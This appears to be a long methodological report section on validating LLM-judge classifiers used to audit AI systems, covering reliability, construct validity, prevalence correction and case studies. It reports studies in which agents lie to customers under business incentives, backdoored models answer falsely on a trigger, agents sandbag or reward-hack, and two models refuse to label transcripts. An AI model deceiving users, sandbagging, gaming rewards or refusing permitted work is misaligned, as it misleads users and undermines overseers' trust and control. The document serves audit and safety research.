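Kutsyk and Zieliński validated the judge only on individual answers, but their main published figure is the hit rate, which counts a question as a success if at least one of the model's five answers is correct. Combining answers this way can magnify a judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly accepts 10% of incorrect answers, and does so independently, about 41% of questions with five incorrect answers will count as successes. An auditor who publishes the share of conversations with at least one lie should likewise validate the labels for whole conversations, not just for single messages.

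### The case for a single expert

Using one rater is sometimes the only practical option, and it can be better than using several. If an expert needs 15 minutes per transcript, labelling 200 transcripts takes 50 hours, and three experts would need 150 hours in total. The transcripts may contain private conversations or unpatched security flaws that a company will show to very few people. One person may apply the rubric more consistently than a changing group, which makes it easier to tell whether a new version of the prompt has improved the classifier.

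A good expert can also be more accurate than a group. If three crowd workers are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority is right about 90% of the time, so an expert who is right 95% of the time would give better reference labels. Calderon and colleagues include a version of their test for comparison with a single expert. Some published studies, including one on how conversations with AI can disempower users, have relied on one person for validation.

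Nobody can tell from a single expert's labels whether the expert is right 95% of the time or 80%. The expert may also have a consistent bias. Someone who sees every omission as harmless will never use the label "concealment", and a classifier that has learned to do the same will appear highly accurate.

The auditor can test the expert's consistency by asking them to relabel some transcripts a few weeks later. If 90% of the yes/no labels stay the same, the expert's average accuracy over the two rounds is at most 95%. This test detects carelessness but not a stable bias, because an expert who ignores omissions will probably ignore them both times.

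Having a second expert label a random sample of 50 transcripts blind is more informative, and adds only 12.5 hours of work in the example above. The sample is too small to measure agreement precisely, but if the experts agree on only 30 of the 50, the auditor will know that the first expert's labels can't be treated as the truth. If no second expert is available, the auditor should report how often the classifier agrees with one named or described expert, and should not call that figure the classifier's accuracy.

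## Testing whether the classifier measures the intended construct

Two raters and a classifier can agree on every transcript and still measure the wrong thing, as when they all labelled an honest misreading of a test log as deception. The auditor needs evidence that the labels show the patterns expected of a measure of deception. Psychologists have studied how to collect such evidence since the 1950s.

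### Validity as a set of predictions

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) dealt with tests of qualities, such as anxiety, that have no correct answers to check the scores against. Cronbach and Meehl proposed writing down a theory's predictions about the quality, which they called a nomological network, and checking whether the scores fit. For deception, the network might include the predictions that an agent deceives more when it benefits from doing so and less when the user can read the log. If the classifier's flags contradict these predictions, the classifier, the theory or the experiment may be wrong, and the result alone doesn't show which.

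In his chapter *Validity* (1989), Samuel Messick argued that validity belongs to the interpretation and use of scores, not to the test itself. He described two main threats to validity. Scores can leave out part of the construct, as when a deception classifier misses concealment, or they can be affected by something irrelevant, such as sloppy writing. Messick also counted the consequences of using a test as part of its validity, which other theorists dispute. The consequences matter either way, because if a developer trains a model against a classifier that ignores omissions, the model may learn to omit information.

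Michael Kane's *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013) treats validation as an argument with several steps, each of which needs its own support. An auditor who claims that a model deceives users in 5.85% of conversations has to show that a transcript labeled deceptive does contain deception, and that the rate in the 10,000 transcripts holds for all the model's conversations. Using that rate to decide whether to delay the model's release would add another step. The classifier's agreement with raters partly supports the step from label to deception, but not the other two.

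According to Chehbouni and colleagues, early studies of LLM judges relied mainly on correlation with human ratings as evidence of validity. They point out that this correlation does little to show that a judge is valid if the human ratings are not valid themselves.

### Does the attribute have to exist?

Under the definition in *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004), a test is valid for measuring an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Correlations can't establish this causal link. If every deceptive report in a validation set happened to be long, word count would correlate with deception without measuring it.

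A high kappa doesn't show that a model is disposed to deceive, which is a serious problem for an audit that claims to measure that disposition. The model may have no such disposition, and the flags may come from a mixture of training habits, prompts and mistakes.

One reply, which fits Kane's approach, is that many useful scores don't refer to a hidden cause. A driving examiner can report how well someone drove on a set of routes without any theory of driving ability. An auditor can likewise report how often an agent's final message contradicted its log, and then has to defend only that claim.

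Another reply is that a definition of validity doesn't tell anyone how to find out whether a test is valid. Borsboom and colleagues accept this, and use a separate word, "validation", for the research that finds out. In practice, much of that research would be the kind Cronbach and Meehl proposed, but the causal definition affects which results should count most. If an auditor changes only whether an agent lied and the label changes too, that is better evidence of validity than a correlation.

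### A worked matrix for deception and error

In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) proposed measuring at least two concepts with at least two methods and comparing the correlations among all the measures. Measures of the same concept should correlate even when the methods differ (convergent validity). They should also correlate more strongly than measures of different concepts do (discriminant validity).

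Suppose the classifier scores 200 transcripts from 0 to 10 for deception, and again for honest error. Raters do the same without seeing the classifier's scores. The correlations, which are invented, come out like this:

| | Deception (classifier) | Error (classifier) | Deception (raters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error (classifier) | 0.75 | | |
| Deception (raters) | 0.60 | 0.45 | |
| Error (raters) | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.30 |

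The classifier's deception scores correlate at 0.60 with the raters' deception scores, which might satisfy an auditor who had asked only about deception. But the classifier's deception scores correlate more strongly with its own error scores (0.75), so it may be giving much the same score under two names. Some of the overlap could be real, since careless agents may also be dishonest, but the raters' deception and error scores correlate at only 0.30. The classifier's deception scores also correlate at 0.50 with the raters' error scores, nearly as high as their correlation with the raters' deception scores.

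The auditor then rewrites the prompt to require the classifier to quote evidence that the agent knew the truth. The correlation between the classifier's and the raters' deception scores rises only from 0.60 to 0.62. But the correlation between the classifier's deception and error scores falls from 0.75 to 0.40, and its deception scores now correlate at only 0.25 with the raters' error scores. The new prompt is much better at telling deception from error, which the auditor would hardly have noticed by checking only agreement with the raters on deception.

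Small differences between correlations in such a table could easily be due to chance. With 200 transcripts, for example, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.60 runs from about 0.50 to 0.68.

Chehbouni and colleagues cite research in which LLM judges often confused qualities such as fluency and relevance, so a score for one may partly reflect the other.

Campbell and Fiske saw reliability and validity as two ends of a scale. Agreement between very similar methods is evidence of reliability, and agreement between very different methods is evidence of validity. Raters who read the same transcript as the classifier, under the same rubric, are using a fairly similar method and can make the same mistakes. A more independent method would be to compare the agent's report with the files it left behind, or to ask the agent the same factual question when it has nothing to gain from a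 false answer.

### Tests an auditor can run

To check content coverage, the auditor can break down the classifier's sensitivity by type of deception. In the running example, it caught 90 of 100 deceptive transcripts. Suppose it caught 78 of 80 falsifications, 8 of 10 equivocations and 4 of 10 concealments. Its overall sensitivity would still be 90%, but its sensitivity to concealment would be 40%. A type missing from the validation set can't lower the overall figure, so the auditor may have to write examples of it.

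Telling a construct from its look-alikes takes pairs of texts that share the misleading feature or swap it around:

| Construct and look-alike | Classifier should flag | Classifier should not flag |
|---|---|---|
| Deception and error | The agent reads a log with two failures and reports that all tests passed | The agent receives a cut-off log that shows no failures and reports that all tests passed |
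| Harm and rude tone | A polite message tells a patient to stop taking heart medication | An insulting message tells the patient to keep taking it |
| Valuing obedience and the topic of obedience | A speech praises obedience | A speech about obedience argues against it |

Ordinary transcripts often can't reveal this kind of failure, because the construct and its look-alike tend to occur together. If most harmful messages in a validation set are rude, a classifier that detects only rudeness will score well, even though it would misclassify both medication messages.

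A known-groups test compares groups that should differ if the theory is right. Cronbach and Meehl's example was a scale of attitudes towards the church, which Thurstone and Chave had checked by comparing church members with people who did not attend. An auditor could compare a model that researchers have trained to deceive with the same model before that training. A classifier that can't tell them apart is probably useless for detecting deception. Passing is weaker evidence, because the groups may differ in other ways. For example, the training might also have made the model's answers shorter. The separation also shouldn't be perfect. Cronbach and Meehl expected groups like these to overlap, since some church members are lukewarm.

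To test the classifier with a planted change, the auditor alters one thing in a transcript and leaves the rest alone. For example, the auditor could take 50 transcripts in which an agent admits that two tests failed, change the admission to "all tests passed", and have the classifier label both versions. The classifier should flag the edited versions. The auditor should also change an irrelevant detail, such as the agent's politeness, and check that the labels stay the same. The edits have to read naturally, or the classifier may react to awkward wording instead of the lie.

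### A judge of values and a questionnaire

*Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, September 2026) tested the validity of an LLM judge, GPT-4o, in several ways. The study gave ten models dilemmas that set two values from psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory against each other. In one dilemma, an athlete about to break a record sees a rival collapse, so achievement conflicts with benevolence. GPT-4o rated from 1 to 6 how closely the author of each answer resembled someone guided by a given value.

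Three data science undergraduates also scored a sample of 150 responses. The judge's scores correlated at 0.748 on average with an individual student's, and the students' scores correlated at 0.760 with each other's. The two figures are comparable because both average over pairs of individual raters, and the researchers calculated both within each value before averaging. The judge therefore scores these responses about as a fourth student might, but no better. By the ceiling formula for noisy ratings, a judge that perfectly tracked what the students' scores had in common would have correlated at about 0.87 with an individual student's. This agreement doesn't show that the students' or the judge's scores are correct.

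GPT-4o agreed slightly more with a second judge, Qwen3.6-plus (0.804), than with the students. The difference is small, but the two models may interpret text in similar ways that people don't, which is the kind of method effect Campbell and Fiske wanted to expose.

The highest correlation, 0.874, comes from a questionnaire. Each model read 40 short portraits, such as one of a person who wants to be rich, and rated how well they matched its own principles. The correlation is between these self-ratings and the scores GPT-4o gave the models' questionnaire answers. For individual models, it ranged from 0.81 to 0.94.

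Zhang and colleagues present this as convergent validity, but the two measures are hardly independent. Each answer contained the model's own score and a sentence or two of reasons, and the paper does not mention removing the score before GPT-4o read the answer. If the score was still there, GPT-4o could have copied it. If it was removed, the test would show that GPT-4o can recover a rating from the model's explanation of it. That result would be useful, but it would reflect GPT-4o's reading comprehension more than the model's values.

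The questionnaire correlation also covers all ten values at once. If most models approve of equality and disapprove of wealth, a judge that based its scores only on the name of the value would do fairly well. The judge was mainly used to score dilemmas, where the study found that models express different priorities from those in the questionnaire.

A more independent test would compare each model's questionnaire ratings with the judge's scores for its answers to the dilemmas. A low correlation would be hard to interpret, though, for the reason Cronbach and Meehl gave. The judge might score the answers poorly, or the models might really express different values in the two settings.

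Better evidence comes from an experiment that Zhang and colleagues ran for another purpose. They gave each model the same dilemmas with a role that favoured a value, with a role that favoured its rival, and with no role. The judge saw the answers but not the prompts. Its scores for the value were in the expected order for 93 of 100 combinations of model and value, and the average gap between the two roles was 2.46 points.

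The three versions used the same dilemmas but deliberately varied the role assigned in the prompt, which helps to separate values from topic. A judge that responded only to the topic would have scored all three versions similarly. The difference in scores supports reading them as measures of the values a text expresses. It can't show which values a model holds, because the prompts assigned the roles.

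### Checking that the agent knew the truth

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (August 2026) separates deception from error before any transcript is classified. It introduces KnownLieBench, a benchmark in which agents handle customer service cases and a written rule determines what each customer is owed. Before each conversation, the model answers a neutral question about the case, such as whether the customer is entitled to a refund to the original card. The researchers score the conversation for deception only if the model answers correctly. In the main condition, the agent has a private business reason to deny the customer's claim, but no instruction to lie.

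An LLM judge then looks for false claims and must quote the agent's exact words for each one. It doesn't see the agent's private instructions, and its prompt prohibits speculation about intent. The judge's task is easier than that of most deception classifiers because it only has to find false claims, while the knowledge check supplies evidence that the agent knew they were false.

An agent could still pass the check and get confused later. To see how often this happened, the researchers ran the same cases without the business incentive. Lie rates were at most 2.1% for each of the 16 models with published control results. The average over all 18 models was about 24% with the incentive and about 69% with explicit instructions to lie. Ordinary confusion is therefore unlikely to explain the increase from 2% to 24%. The comparison is also a known-groups test, because theory predicts that lie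 rates will rise in this order across the three conditions.

However, the knowledge check covers only whether the agent knew the customer was owed a refund. An agent that knew this may not have known that a deadline it mentioned was false. In about a third of the conversations where the agent lied under the incentive, it also told the customer about the remedy at some point. Leaving out the lies in these conversations lowers the rate from 21.9% to 14.7% among the 15 models with stored transcripts.

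To validate the judge, two annotators labelled 60 items without seeing its output, then settled their disagreements. On each of two sets of 30 items, a candidate judge needed a kappa of at least 0.70 with the agreed labels and a "false-positive rate" of at most 15%. The annotators labelled the second set only after the researchers had fixed the judge's prompt, so nobody could adjust the prompt to fit those labels. The paper does not report whether the researchers also set the thresholds before seeing the results. If they set them afterwards, meeting the thresholds is much weaker evidence that the judge is valid.

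GPT-5.1, the judge in the main experiments, reached kappas of 0.80 and 0.83 and a false-positive rate of 9.3%. That rate is the share of the judge's lie labels that the annotators rejected, so the judge's precision was about 91%. "False-positive rate" usually means the share of honest conversations wrongly flagged as lies, which the 9.3% figure does not measure.

With only 30 items per set, chance can affect which judges pass. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed because its kappa on the first set was 0.64, though it scored 1.00 on the second. Its pooled kappa of 0.811 was almost the same as GPT-5.1's 0.815.

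The researchers also excluded one of the judge's questions from its verdicts on discriminant grounds. The judge's answers about whether the agent used pressure, such as a deadline, disagreed with human labels in about a third of cases and overlapped substantially with its answers about whether the agent persisted after the customer objected. The researchers kept the answers about pressure for inspection.

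### When the data have no deception labels

*Confidently Deceptive* had no answer key for deception. Its benchmarks provide a reference for each question, such as the true statement or the honest course of action, but the models wrote new responses, and comparing a false response with the reference can't show whether it is a lie or a mistake. Under the judge's rubric, disagreement with the reference therefore doesn't establish deception, and "none" means there is too little evidence of deception, without certifying that the response is correct or safe.

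The judge's F1 score against human labels was 0.916 for deceptive responses. The study also contains evidence from the models' own ratings of how likely their answers were to be true, which the researchers removed before the judge read the responses. A lie should come with a lower rating than an honest mistake, so flagged responses should have lower ratings than unflagged ones.

Responses that the judge flagged as deceptive tended to have lower reported belief than unflagged ones. This held for both models in the main analysis, on two benchmarks and under prompts that did not ask for false answers. The measure was AUROC, here the chance that a randomly chosen flagged response has lower reported belief than a randomly chosen unflagged one, so 0.5 means no relationship. The values were 0.88 and 0.86 for Qwen3-32B, and 0.72 and 0.83 for GLM-4.7-Flash. The study tested whether low belief could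 reveal deception, but the result also supports the judge's labels. The labels and the belief reports aren't fully independent, since the judge read the model's reasoning, where the same doubts may have appeared.

A model's reported belief in an answer might only reflect whether the answer is correct. The test for this used models with a planted flaw that makes them answer falsely when a question contains a trigger, such as a female name. If reported belief only tracked correctness, it would be low for all of these false answers. Instead, two of the models rated their false answers about 85% likely to be true on average.

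Low belief therefore indicates more than a wrong answer. But the result exposes a gap in the method, because a model that learned a falsehood in training may report it with full confidence. An auditor relying on reported belief would count such answers as errors, even if someone had planted them to mislead users.

### Checks without any labels

A Norwegian public agency choosing a model to give advice in Norwegian may have no labelled safety benchmark. Simula developed the open-source tool *SimpleAudit* with the Norwegian Directorate of Health for this situation. One model plays a user and probes the model under test, and a judge rates the severity of any failure. In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) propose three checks to use instead of agreement with human labels.

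The first check is a known-groups test of whether the scores separate a normal model from a copy whose refusals were deliberately disabled. With the two larger local models as judge and prober, the AUROC was between 0.89 and 1.00, so a normal run usually scored as safer than a run without refusals.

The researchers also checked whether differences in scores come mainly from the model under test. They varied that model, the prober and the judge, and measured each one's effect with partial η². This statistic compares the variation due to one factor with the variation that none of the factors explains. The model under test had the largest effect (0.52), but the prober (0.28) and the judge (0.25) also mattered. Each value is calculated against a different total, so the three can add up to more than 1.

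The remaining check is whether scores stabilise over repeated runs. For normal models, a single run was typically 8.3 points out of 100 away from the average of ten runs, while an average of nine runs was only 0.9 points away. This doesn't show that ten runs are stable to within about a point, as Gautam and colleagues conclude, because the nine runs came from the same ten. Leaving out one run moves the average by a ninth of that run's distance from it, so the second gap would be about a ninth of the first (8.3 / 9 is 0.9) however noisy the scores were.

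If the runs are roughly normally distributed, two new sets of ten runs would typically differ by about 4 points. That is a large difference for a tool meant to support comparisons based on gaps of 5 to 20 points. The paper's comparison of two Norwegian-language candidates used 36 scenarios instead of eight, and its runs seem to have varied less, so its larger gaps are probably reliable.

A tool can pass all three checks without measuring safety. A scorer that only counts refusals would separate a normal model from one with its refusals disabled, and its scores would depend mostly on the model under test and could be very stable. But it would also give its highest score to a model that refused to tell a parent what to do about a poisoned child. Gautam and colleagues state that their checks don't establish construct validity, and that comparing the normal and altered models covers only differences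 in trained refusals. They suggest trying the checks on deliberately bad scorers and comparing the results with human judgment. More than one of the 38 scores in Petri, Anthropic's auditing tool, also passed, so passing doesn't show which concept a score measures.

The checks also don't test whether the scenarios cover what the agency cares about. In the comparison, the Borealis model scored as safer than Gemma 3 overall at every size, although the gap at the smallest size was within the noise. But Borealis had more critical failures in the language category at three of the four sizes. An agency that cared most about that category could reasonably prefer Gemma, and only people who know the service can decide how much weight the category deserves.

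The agency could also write its own test pairs without using a benchmark. Each pair would contain a needless refusal and a safe, useful answer to the same question, and twenty pairs would take a day or two to write. A scorer that counted refusals would rank the refusal above the useful answer in nearly every pair.

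## Turning classifier labels into rates and comparisons between models

A classifier can measure the right concept and still produce a badly wrong rate. The one in the running example catches 90% of deceptive transcripts and correctly passes 95% of honest ones, but when only 1% of transcripts are deceptive, it flags 5.85%. An auditor can work back from 5.85% to 1% with the exact error rates, but often can't with estimates from a small sample.

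### Correcting the flag rate

Rearranging the formula for the flag rate separates the false alarms from the real cases:

flag rate = (1 − specificity) + prevalence × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The first part, 5% here, is the share the classifier would flag if the model never deceived anyone. Each percentage point of real deception adds 0.85 points to the flag rate. If the model's deception rate doubled from 1% to 2%, the flag rate would rise from 5.85% to 6.70%, a relative increase of only about 15%.

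Solving for prevalence gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

prevalence = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.0585 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0085 / 0.85 = 0.01, or 1%.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recommends this correction for LLM judges and works out when the raw rate is too high or too low. The example's classifier overstates true rates below one third and understates those above it. If half of the transcripts were deceptive, it would flag 47.5% of all transcripts.

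### Why 100 honest transcripts are too few

To estimate specificity, the auditor needs transcripts that people have labelled as honest. Suppose there are 100 of them, and the classifier wrongly flags seven instead of the expected five. The estimated specificity is then 0.93, and the corrected rate is

(0.0585 + 0.93 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.93 − 1) = −0.0115 / 0.83 = −0.014

A deception rate cannot be −1.4%, but the auditor got this estimate by an ordinary procedure. With a true specificity of 0.95, the estimate turns negative whenever the classifier wrongly flags six or more of the 100, which happens 38% of the time. If it wrongly flags only three, the estimate is 3.3%. Some software replaces negative estimates with zero, and a zero can look like evidence that the model never deceives anyone.

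Lee and colleagues give a formula for the uncertainty:

variance ≈ [*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − θ)² × *c*(1 − *c*)/*m*₀ + θ² × *s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁] / (*s* + *c* − 1)²

Here *p* is the flag rate among the *n* transcripts that only the classifier has labelled, θ is the corrected prevalence, *s* is sensitivity and *c* is specificity. The validation set contains *m*₀ honest transcripts and *m*₁ deceptive ones. With 100 of each, uncertainty about specificity accounts for about 99% of the variance. Uncertainty about sensitivity adds little because the formula multiplies it by θ², which is 0.0001.

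Even if the classifier correctly passed 95 of the 100 honest transcripts, the 95% confidence interval that Lee and colleagues recommend would put the deception rate between 0% and about 5%, so the auditor couldn't say whether the model deceives anyone at all. With 1,000 honest transcripts, the margin of error would still be about 1.7 percentage points.

The honest transcripts also have to resemble those in the audit. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested detectors on runs in which an attacker had taken control of an agent. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879, but when 2% of runs were attacks and the rest were ordinary, its precision was 11.7%. Precision fell to 7.6% when the rest were a mixture of ordinary runs and "hard negatives", harmless runs that are easy to mistake for attacks, and to 3.9% when they were all hard negatives. An auditor who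 validates a classifier on easy honest transcripts will overestimate its specificity, subtract too few false alarms and report too high a rate.

### Prediction-powered inference

Another method, prediction-powered inference, doesn't need separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. It measures how much the classifier overcounts on average, and subtracts that:

1. The classifier labels the 10,000 transcripts and flags 5.85%.
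2. The auditor draws another 2,000 transcripts at random from the same traffic, and both people and the classifier label them. Suppose people find 20 deceptive transcripts, and the classifier flags 18 of those and 99 honest ones, making 117 flags.
3. The classifier has overcounted by 117 − 20 = 97 transcripts in 2,000, or 4.85 percentage points.
4. Subtracting this from the flag rate gives 5.85% − 4.85% = 1.00%.

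A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human labels and uses the classifier only to adjust them:

prevalence = human rate in the sample + λ × (flag rate in the full set − flag rate in the sample)

If λ is 1, this is the same as the four steps above, and if λ is 0, it ignores the classifier. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* derives the value of λ that gives the most precise estimate, which is 0.13 in the example. About 15% of flagged transcripts are deceptive, compared with 0.1% of unflagged ones, so an extra flag indicates much less than one extra case of deception on average. Ordinary prediction-powered inference counts each extra flag as a whole case, which makes its estimate noisier.

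The variance formulas in the two papers give these approximate 95% margins of error, in percentage points, for 10,000 transcripts with only the classifier's labels and 2,000 with both kinds:

| Method | True rate 1% | True rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±0.44 | ±2.01 |
| Rogan-Gladen | ±1.25 | ±1.65 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±1.07 | ±1.44 |
| PPI++ | ±0.41 | ±1.28 |

When 1% of transcripts are deceptive, human labels alone give a better estimate of the rate than either Rogan-Gladen or ordinary prediction-powered inference. PPI++ is slightly better than human labels alone, but only by as much as adding about 240 human labels would be. When the rate is 30%, using the classifier helps as much as adding about 3,000 labels.

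*Efficient Inference* proves that, in large samples, prediction-powered inference is always more precise than Rogan-Gladen, and that no method is more precise than PPI++ for yes/no labels under the same assumptions. One of those assumptions is that the labelled transcripts are a random sample of the audited material.

Suppose instead that the auditor deliberately includes 1,000 deceptive transcripts among the 2,000 labelled ones, to have enough of them. The classifier flags 900 of these and 50 of the honest ones, so it appears to undercount by 2.5 points. Prediction-powered inference would then wrongly raise the estimate from 5.85% to 8.35%. Rogan-Gladen would still give 1%, because the mix of honest and deceptive transcripts doesn't affect sensitivity or specificity. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan-Gladen for this reason, though it works only if the classifier's error rates are the same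 in the validation set as in the audit. An auditor with a random sample should use PPI++. If the sample isn't random but the auditor knows each transcript's chance of selection, weighting the transcripts accordingly can also fix the problem.

An auditor who only wants the rate in the 10,000 transcripts and can get 2,000 human labels has a better option. Raters could read all 585 flagged transcripts and a random 1,415 of the 9,415 unflagged ones. They would find the 90 deceptive transcripts among the flagged ones. If they also found two in the unflagged sample, that would imply about 13 among all the unflagged transcripts, for a total of 103, or 1.03%. The 95% interval would run from about 0.9% to 1.4%, assuming the raters' labels are right.

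### Measuring rare violations on a platform

Pinterest deals with much rarer events. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company estimates the share of each day's views that go to content violating a given policy. Pinterest samples posts and uses an LLM to label them.

A purely random sample would contain few violations, so Pinterest makes a post's chance of selection proportional to its views multiplied by a risk score from an existing safety model. The estimate then weights each post by one divided by its chance of selection. Tripling a post's risk score therefore makes it three times as likely to be sampled but cuts its weight to a third. In production, using the risk score raised the share of violating posts in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11.

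The risk score affects which posts the LLM reads, but not how it labels them, so a poor score makes the estimate less precise without biasing it. In a simulation, badly degraded scores widened the confidence interval by 63%, but the bias stayed below 0.3% of the true rate. Relying too heavily on the score can also make the estimate less precise. Raising the score to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide, because a few posts with very large weights dominated the estimate. Auditors could use the same method to choose transcripts for human raters.

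Weighting doesn't correct the LLM's mistakes. Dobi and colleagues give an example in which 0.1% of views go to violations and the LLM catches 90% of these, with a false positive rate of 0.1%. In a million views, it would correctly flag 900 of the 1,000 violations and wrongly flag 999 of the other 999,000. The measured rate would be 0.19%, about 90% too high. If the LLM caught only half of the violations, the measured rate would still be 50% too high. When violations are this rare, false positives affect the measured rate far more than missed violations do. The example is hypothetical because Pinterest keeps its actual prevalence figures confidential.

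Dobi and colleagues tune their prompts to reduce false positives while keeping enough sensitivity, and plan their validation around the number of non-violating posts that people label. To show with 95% confidence that a false positive rate is below 0.1%, an auditor needs about 3,000 such posts with no false positives among them.

Pinterest normally uses the uncorrected rate and applies the Rogan-Gladen correction when the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. In the example above, the false positive rate is more than half the measured rate. A small change in the false positive rate could also look like a trend. If it rose from 0.1% to 0.2%, the measured rate would rise from 0.19% to 0.29% with no change in what users saw. When a measured rate jumps, Pinterest has the LLM label the same posts again and sends the most influential positives to experts before accepting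 the change as real.

### A false difference between two models

Comparing two models can go wrong in the same way. Suppose that both deceive users in 1% of conversations and the classifier catches 90% of these cases for each. Model B writes in a more confident style, which the classifier more often mistakes for deception, so specificity is 0.95 on model A's transcripts but 0.93 on model B's:

| | Model A | Model B |
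|---|---|---|
| True deception rate | 1.00% | 1.00% |
| Flag rate | 5.85% | 7.83% |
| Corrected with model A's error rates | 1.0% | 3.3% |
| Corrected with each model's own error rates | 1.0% | 1.0% |

With 10,000 transcripts from each model, the difference in flag rates would be highly statistically significant, even though the two models deceive users equally often. More transcripts would only make the auditor more certain of the wrong conclusion. Using model A's error rates to correct both figures exaggerates the false difference, so that model B appears to deceive users more than three times as often as model A.

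*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) studies this shortcut, which saves labelling a second model's output. The shortcut divides any difference in error rates by sensitivity + specificity − 1, a quantity known as Youden's J. J is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one that flags true cases and non-cases equally often, so the worse the classifier, the more the shortcut magnifies the difference.

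Fiedler had LLM judges decide whether two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, had answered exam questions correctly. One judge had a J of 0.64 for Gemma's answers and 0.67 for Qwen's on mathematics, but 0.18 and 0.53 on biology. In this test, using the same error rates for both models could reverse the comparison, producing a confident estimate that the more accurate model was the less accurate one. PPI++ performed better in Fiedler's simulations because it uses labelled answers from each model.

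Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between them. This would reveal the failure in biology, but it can miss differences that matter when the behaviour is rare. In the deception example, J is 0.85 for model A and 0.83 for model B, a difference that most audits would ignore. If sensitivity on model B's transcripts were 0.92 instead of 0.90, J would be identical for the two models, but model B's flag rate would still be about two percentage points higher. Auditors of rare behaviour should compare specificity directly. They would need about 2,200 honest transcripts from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 0.95 and 0.93.

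### Fewer false alarms at MagicSchool

Auditors who use flags to decide what to read care more about precision than about an unbiased rate. Low precision was a problem for MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for teachers and students. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) reports that a second LLM judge did not confirm 94% of the 140,000 failures that the company's evaluators had flagged in six months. An update to a judge model once cut the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in a day, although the product had not got worse.

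The researchers changed 21 evaluators, each looking for one kind of failure, such as mishandling a crisis or praising a student too much. They chose a judge model for each and often ran it several times, counting a failure only if every run found one. They also rewrote many of the rubrics to pass unclear or minor cases. On 2,482 synthetic test cases, flags fell from 4,002 to 88, while correct flags rose from 24 (0.6% of all flags) to 43 (49%).

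In each round, the 21 evaluators gave about 52,000 verdicts on these cases. The share that were false alarms fell from about 7.6% to 0.09%. Half of the remaining flags were still wrong, because real failures were just as rare as false alarms.

A precision of 49% is probably optimistic for new material, because the researchers tuned the evaluators on the same cases they used to measure the improvement. People reviewed all 88 of the later flags, but fixed rules sorted some of the 4,002 earlier ones. This difference in checking could also help explain why the number of correct flags rose from 24 to 43.

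Requiring several runs to agree can reduce sensitivity. If the classifier in the running example made its mistakes independently on each run, requiring three runs to flag a transcript would leave about one false alarm in 10,000 transcripts, but would catch only 73 of the 100 deceptive ones. In practice, a model given the same prompt tends to repeat its mistakes, so false alarms and sensitivity would both fall by less.

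Rohlfs and colleagues checked that the new evaluators still caught all 570 examples in a set of blatant failures. They didn't measure how many moderate failures the evaluators now miss, and some of the new rubrics include instructions to let such cases pass. Letting them pass is reasonable for a reading queue meant to find problems worth fixing, but anyone calculating a failure rate from these flags should describe it as a rate of blatant failures.

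### A gate that let defects through

Too few flags can be just as misleading. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. People read its conversations in full and compared what they found with the output of an automated quality gate. In one batch, the gate caught 2 of 9 recurring problems. In another, it flagged none of 100 conversations, although people confirmed 23 defects in them. With all the batches pooled, the gate caught an estimated 18% of recurring problems.

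The main fault lay outside the LLM judge. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge noted suspected bugs in 125, and 114 of those notes described problems with the cart or with confirming an order. But the judge could only score intent, brand voice and personalization, so it filed 113 of the 114 under brand voice. The gate did not use these scores. It failed a conversation only when the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. The 18% therefore measures the whole system, and a better judge would not have raised it.

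No correction can recover a rate from a gate that never flags anything. Its sensitivity is 0 and its specificity is 1, so the Rogan-Gladen formula becomes 0 / 0. If the gate flagged 1% of conversations, all correctly, a sensitivity of 2 in 9 would imply a true rate of 4.5%. But that sensitivity is estimated from only nine recurring problems, so its 95% interval runs from 6% to 55%, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 16%. The calculation also assumes that the gate catches the same share of defective conversations as of recurring problems, which nobody has measured.

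### Estimating a rate or catching every case

Hall and Thompson advise using AI auditors to estimate rates, not to catch every case. They base this advice largely on their rerun of a test built by METR (2025), whose MALT dataset contains 10,919 transcripts of agents working on software and research tasks. METR's best monitors caught 80% to 90% of reward hacking and sandbagging with a false positive rate of 5%. Hall and Thompson changed METR's prompt little but added newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Opus 4.8. The strongest models did better than METR's monitors on reward hacking but missed about a fifth of the sandbagging. Two other recent models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to label the transcripts.

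How well these auditors can estimate a rate depends on how common the behaviour is. METR's staff and contractors confirmed 1,014 runs as harmless. If an auditor used all of them and measured a false positive rate of 5%, the 95% interval would be 3.8% to 6.5%. With a sensitivity of 90% and a flag rate of 5.85%, the corrected rate could be from zero to about 2.4%. For a behaviour that occurs in 30% of transcripts, the same uncertainty would give a range of only about 29% to 31%. Hall and Thompson's advice therefore holds for common behaviour, but estimating a rate near 1% requires far more human labels than METR's dataset provides.

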